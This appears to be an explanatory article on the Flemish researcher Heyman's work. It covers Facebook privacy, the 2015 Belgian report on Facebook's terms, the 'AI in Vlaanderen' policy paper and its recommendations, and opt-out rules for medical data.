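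This reply justifies using the tools in addition to accountability, but not as a replacement for it. The workshop helps others hold the town to account if the town then records its decisions, makes a named official responsible for them and gives residents a way to complain. In its findings from the UNESCO project, the centre likewise calls for assigned responsibilities and monitoring on top of principles.

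Agreement in a workshop can also hide a conflict. Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij and Kenniscentrum Digisprong consulted an advisory board from the education sector for their vision paper, *Responsible AI in Flemish Education*, and looked for what the members had in common. They state openly that the text leaves out each organisation's specific positions. This makes broad support possible, but a school that has to choose between two competing values may need the arguments that the paper omits.

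There is no public evidence that the centre's tools or the Human-AI Collaboration Cards have changed a decision about an AI system. Organisations do want help. Telecompaper's *Belgian CIOs name AI governance biggest priority* reports that making AI ethical, compliant and explainable was among the most frequently mentioned priorities in a survey of more than 300 Belgian IT decision-makers by the industry group Beltug. But TNO found that responsible AI remained difficult in practice despite the large supply of tools, so another card set may help less than giving someone the time and authority to act on existing ones.

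## What has Heyman argued about privacy, AI and regulation?

Heyman researched Facebook before he turned to AI. He co-wrote most of his work on both subjects, and his solo writing is about Facebook.

### How Facebook makes money from its users

In *Hier vloekt men niet, Facebook ziet alles* ("No swearing here, Facebook sees everything"), Heyman, Daems and colleagues (2013) explained social networks to the general public. Almost 63 per cent of people in Flanders had a Facebook account at the time. The title plays on a print that once hung on walls all over Catholic Flanders, even in cafés.

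In his own chapter, Heyman asks why Facebook is free. Users pay no money, so the company earns its income through their personal data, which it uses to build profiles, personalise advertising and filter what each user sees. Heyman describes how subtle changes to Facebook's settings and terms kept increasing its control over the data and the content. In the introduction, he and two of his co-authors say they want readers to enjoy the benefits of social networks knowingly, and that the book is not a manifesto against them. They asked what users, governments and the industry could each do to protect personal data.

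Heyman took the subject further in his doctorate, which also covered how the commodification of personal information affected online communication, according to SMIT. A user who "likes" a brand of coffee, for example, may only want to tell her friends that she likes it, but Facebook can use the click to place her in a group of coffee drinkers and charge an advertiser to reach that group.

### Privacy from other users and privacy from the platform

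Heyman, De Wolf and Pierson (2014) distinguish two kinds of privacy in *Evaluating social media privacy settings for personal and advertising purposes*. The first is privacy between users, such as whether an employer can see an employee's party photos. The second is privacy between a user and a third party, such as an advertiser or the platform itself. An employee who hides the photos from everyone she knows gains a good deal of the first kind but none of the second, because the platform still has the photos.

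Heyman and his co-authors drew on the sociologist Erving Goffman to explain privacy between users. Goffman compared everyday life to a performance for an audience. People behave differently in front of friends than in front of an employer, and they lose privacy when the wrong audience is watching. Privacy from third parties concerns the data that represent a person when a company searches large collections for patterns. To explain this kind of privacy, Heyman and his co-authors used the idea that audiences are a commodity, because a medium attracts people and sells their attention to advertisers. The idea goes back to the media economist Dallas Smythe.

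They then examined the privacy settings of Facebook, LinkedIn and Twitter and made a flowchart of the choices. Users had more options for controlling what other users saw than what the service or third parties received. They argued that the networks, and to a lesser extent researchers, treated the two kinds of privacy as one, which misled both users and the public debate. A company could truthfully advertise its many privacy settings while offering few that limited its own use of the data.

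The comparison also separates settings that affect a network's revenue from those that do not. The networks were more generous with settings that had little effect on their revenue, which fits a commercial motive but does not prove one. The study did not establish what users themselves expected, which the authors named as the next step.

They also suggested linking their distinction to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's work. *Social Media, Delinguistification and Colonization of Lifeworld* (Heyman and Pierson, 2015) uses his ideas to examine how social media upset the balance between private, commercial and public space. Habermas's "lifeworld" is the part of life in which people reach an understanding by talking to each other. He contrasts it with systems such as the market and the state, which coordinate people through money and power. He uses "colonisation" for cases where these systems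 take over matters that people would otherwise settle by talking. For example, a chat among friends about coffee belongs to the lifeworld, while an auction for the right to show them a coffee advertisement belongs to the market.

For *An Explorative Mapping of the Belgian Social Media Marketing Value Network* (2014), Heyman and Pierson interviewed experts from marketing companies and industry organisations. The experts confirmed that they could use many kinds of personal information, but in practice they kept to age, gender, location and language. They considered the other data unreliable, were unsure what the law allowed, and feared that intrusive questions would scare off potential customers.

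This small exploratory study covered part of the Belgian market and examined marketers' use of the data, not Facebook's. Facebook could collect far more than its customers asked for. Still, the finding counts against the assumption that companies exploit all the data they can get. It also suggests that legal uncertainty can protect people's privacy, although that uncertainty may also deter harmless uses.

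### The 2015 report on Facebook's terms

Heyman next took part in a legal examination of Facebook. The Belgian Privacy Commission, then the country's data protection regulator, commissioned researchers at KU Leuven and VUB to study the new policies and terms that Facebook introduced on 30 January 2015, a date given by the media law blog Inforrm. Van Alsenoy, Verdoodt, Heyman and three colleagues (2015) published the result as *From social media service to advertising network*. They do not say who wrote which part, and they present the findings as their own rather than the regulator's.

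Heyman and his co-authors objected mainly to how Facebook obtained consent. European data protection law at the time required Facebook to get users' consent for much of what it did with their data, including targeted advertising. Valid consent had to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the authors doubted that Facebook met any of these conditions. People joined because everyone else was on the network, and they could not accept its basic functions while refusing commercial profiling. Facebook described its purposes in vague phrases such as "Provide, Improve and Develop Services", and few people read such policies anyway. For advertising based on people's behaviour, it relied on an opt-out, treating users who did nothing as if they had agreed. The authors concluded that this was not legally valid consent.

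The report also applied the distinction from the 2014 article. Facebook's Privacy Basics tutorial covered only what other users could see or do, not the settings for advertising or outside apps. Users could choose an audience for each post, but Facebook could later use anything they added to the site for targeting. It could also turn a "like" into a Sponsored Story, an advertisement that showed the user's name and picture to others, and users could avoid this only if they stopped liking things.

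Facebook also gathered information about people without an account through the "like" button on many websites, even if they never clicked it. Van Alsenoy and colleagues concluded that this tracking of non-users breached European rules on electronic privacy. They did, however, describe Facebook's more prominent explanation of its practices as an important step forward.

Facebook published a reply in April 2015 titled "Setting the record straight on a Belgian academic report". It wrote that apps would no longer receive a user's full friend list, only the friends who already used the app, and only if the user chose to share them. In the August version of their report, the researchers noted that Facebook's settings page and data policy still described the old practice.

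The privacy commission took Facebook to court in 2015 over the tracking of non-users. That November, a Brussels court ordered the company to stop. An appeal court overturned the order in 2016, ruling that Belgian courts had no jurisdiction over Facebook's Irish company. In 2018 a Brussels court again ruled against Facebook.

### Heyman's own statements

In an undated VUB profile from around the time of his doctorate, Heyman says that Facebook has a hidden power that people take for granted, and that he likes to challenge this by pointing out that things were different only six months earlier. He says companies present one future as inevitable, in which people give up more and more rights and become more dependent. He complains that with new media, nobody ever asks "can we take a turn in the other direction?"

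VUB also lists a press item from 13 January 2016, "Geef toe, uw privacy kan u gestolen worden" (roughly, "Admit it, you couldn't care less about your privacy"), and describes it as an essay in a second entry. VUB files both entries under expert comment, so it is unclear whether Heyman wrote the piece or a journalist quoted him.

Heyman does not appear to have written a newspaper opinion piece or given a published interview about AI, so the evidence for his views on it comes from the texts he signed with others. He was due to give a keynote at FARI on 8 May 2026, as part of the Networked Learning Conference, but the organisers published no title or summary for it.

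### "Assisted intelligence"

The policy paper *AI in Vlaanderen* is the broadest of Heyman's signed texts. He is listed last, after Bart De Moor, Maarten De Vos, Celine Vens and Ann Nowé. The paper's report number, 23-30, suggests that it came out in 2023.

The authors describe AI as a "system technology", one that eventually changes every part of society, as energy, information technology and biotechnology did. Each built on earlier technologies. AI, for instance, needed the mathematics of optimisation, the transistor and the huge amounts of data that computer networks produce. They use this history to temper expectations by presenting AI as one more step in a long development rather than a sudden break.

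They are also sceptical of the word "intelligence". The steam engine had a regulator with two spinning balls that kept its speed constant, and a toilet cistern stops filling when it is full. Both measure something, compare it with a desired value and respond, but nobody calls them intelligent. The authors see much of AI as automation of this kind on a far larger scale. They attribute even the breakthrough of AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicted the structure of about 200 million proteins, to extensive automation, although no group of people could have done the same.

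They therefore suggest replacing "artificial" with "assisted". Assisted intelligence would be technology that helps people make decisions and takes over dull, repetitive work. They also consider "automated" and "augmented".

"Assisted" is a good description of a program that points out a suspicious spot on a scan to a radiologist. It is less suitable for a system that acts on its own, and it can be too favourable a description of one that only appears to assist, such as a ranking program whose top five applicants the recruiter always invites. The term also does little to clarify who is in charge in a more extreme example from the paper itself, in which cameras identify traffic offenders automatically and the state then restricts their access to loans.

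The authors judged that AI was still in its infancy and that a newborn foal was many times more intelligent than the most advanced Tesla. AI systems in late 2026 can do far more than the ones they described.

### Six recommendations for Flanders

De Moor and colleagues first recommend funding basic research, including research into why an algorithm arrives at a particular answer and how to explain it. They argue that many innovations began with curiosity rather than a short-term goal. They also ask the government to keep supporting initiatives started by researchers, as it did with imec, and to set clear performance targets every five years. They took part in the Flemish AI programme, so they had an interest in both recommendations.

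Their third recommendation is to choose niches instead of regretting that Europe has no Google. They suggest health care, ports, energy and water networks, and cultural heritage. The fourth is to involve citizens as well as companies, universities and government, and to invest in education throughout people's careers. They write that no diploma will stay valid for a whole career, so people need something more like a subscription to training.

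The fifth recommendation concerns who benefits from AI. Politicians often know too little about the technology, the law leaves gaps, and society has to decide what it wants as well as what is possible. The authors call for better scientific information for ministers and members of parliament, and for a wider debate on the military use of AI. They also propose a Flemish council to monitor new technology and assess its effects on society.

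The joint paper is more accepting of technological change than Heyman was in his remarks on Facebook. He had objected to companies that present a single future, whereas the paper treats the spread of AI as almost certain. The two positions are compatible if people can still choose how to use AI, as the fifth recommendation assumes. But the paper devotes more space to how Flanders can take part in this development than to when it should refuse.

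### Does Europe regulate too eagerly?

Under the same recommendation, De Moor and colleagues repeat a quip that the United States innovates, China copies and Europe regulates. They add that Europe sometimes tries so hard to be the best pupil in the class that it makes full use of AI impossible. But they also warn that gaps in the law can make anything permissible that nobody has banned, and they want a balance between regulation and useful applications.

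Their own evidence gives the complaint little support. They cite the AI barometer, a survey of Flemish companies done for the government, which found that only a quarter used AI. The main obstacles were a lack of knowledge and skills, difficulty recruiting people who had them, and uncertainty about what AI could do for the business and whether it would pay off. They conclude that data protection, unclear liability and ethical concerns seemed to play a rather limited part.

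Each claim could be true of different organisations. A hospital that wants to train a cancer model on patient records runs into legal problems immediately, while a furniture maker that has no idea what to do with AI never gets far enough to have any. Rules could therefore obstruct some of the most valuable projects and still barely show up in a survey of ordinary companies, though the authors do not make this argument. Medical data are their only worked example of regulation holding AI back, so their evidence supports a complaint about health research much better than one about European regulation in general.

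The survey was also conducted while the EU was still drafting the AI Act, so it cannot show how companies have responded to that law. The EU later postponed the high-risk rules, which eases the burden for now but does not address the skills shortage reported in the barometer.

Heyman's later work puts more emphasis on the risks of too little regulation. In their 2024 review, he and Frederic Heymans criticised AI guidelines for relying too heavily on self-regulation. Since both texts have several authors, the difference may reflect his co-authors' views as much as a change in his own.

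### Medical data: opt in or opt out?

De Moor and colleagues argue that the GDPR, among other things, has made sharing medical data almost impossible, even though a neural network that diagnoses cancer has to learn from many patients. Most rules require people to opt in, and few do so unprompted, partly because they are often poorly informed. De Moor and colleagues would prefer an opt-out system, in which researchers may use the data unless the patient objects. They compare it to organ donation in Belgium, where the law presumes consent. They insist on an absolute guarantee of privacy and anonymity, and believe adequate technical solutions exist.

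Part of the problem may lie outside the GDPR, which allows medical research on grounds other than consent if national or EU law provides safeguards. The case for an opt-out system is still serious, because a model trained only on a small and unusual group of volunteers may work badly for everyone else.

The comparison with organ donation is weaker, because donation after death happens once and for a clear purpose, while researchers can copy a living person's records and reuse them for years in projects that nobody has yet thought of. It is also hard to guarantee complete anonymity. A rare disease, a birth year and a postcode may be enough to identify someone, and removing such details can make the data less useful.

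Heyman judged opt-outs very differently in a 2015 report on Facebook that he co-authored with Van Alsenoy and colleagues. They rejected Facebook's opt-out because doing nothing is not the same as agreeing. Both texts start from the observation that most people leave the default as it is, but this is a reason to protect them by default in the Facebook report and a reason to include their data by default in the AI paper.

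How the data is used may explain much of the difference. Facebook wanted to sell advertising, while the AI paper is about medical research that could help other patients. Facebook also legally needed its users' consent, whereas a parliament can permit research without individual consent and attach conditions to it. This may not reassure a patient who distrusts the hospital's commercial partners, because the question Heyman raised about Facebook, of who else receives the data, applies here too.

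The EU has since chosen an opt-out too. Its regulation on the European Health Data Space, adopted in 2025, lets researchers and companies apply for a permit to reuse health data, including to train AI, without asking each patient. Patients can opt out without giving a reason, though member states may make exceptions for certain public-interest purposes. Permit holders work with anonymised or pseudonymised data in a secure environment, and the regulation bans using the data for advertising. Under the adopted text, most of these rules apply from March 2029.
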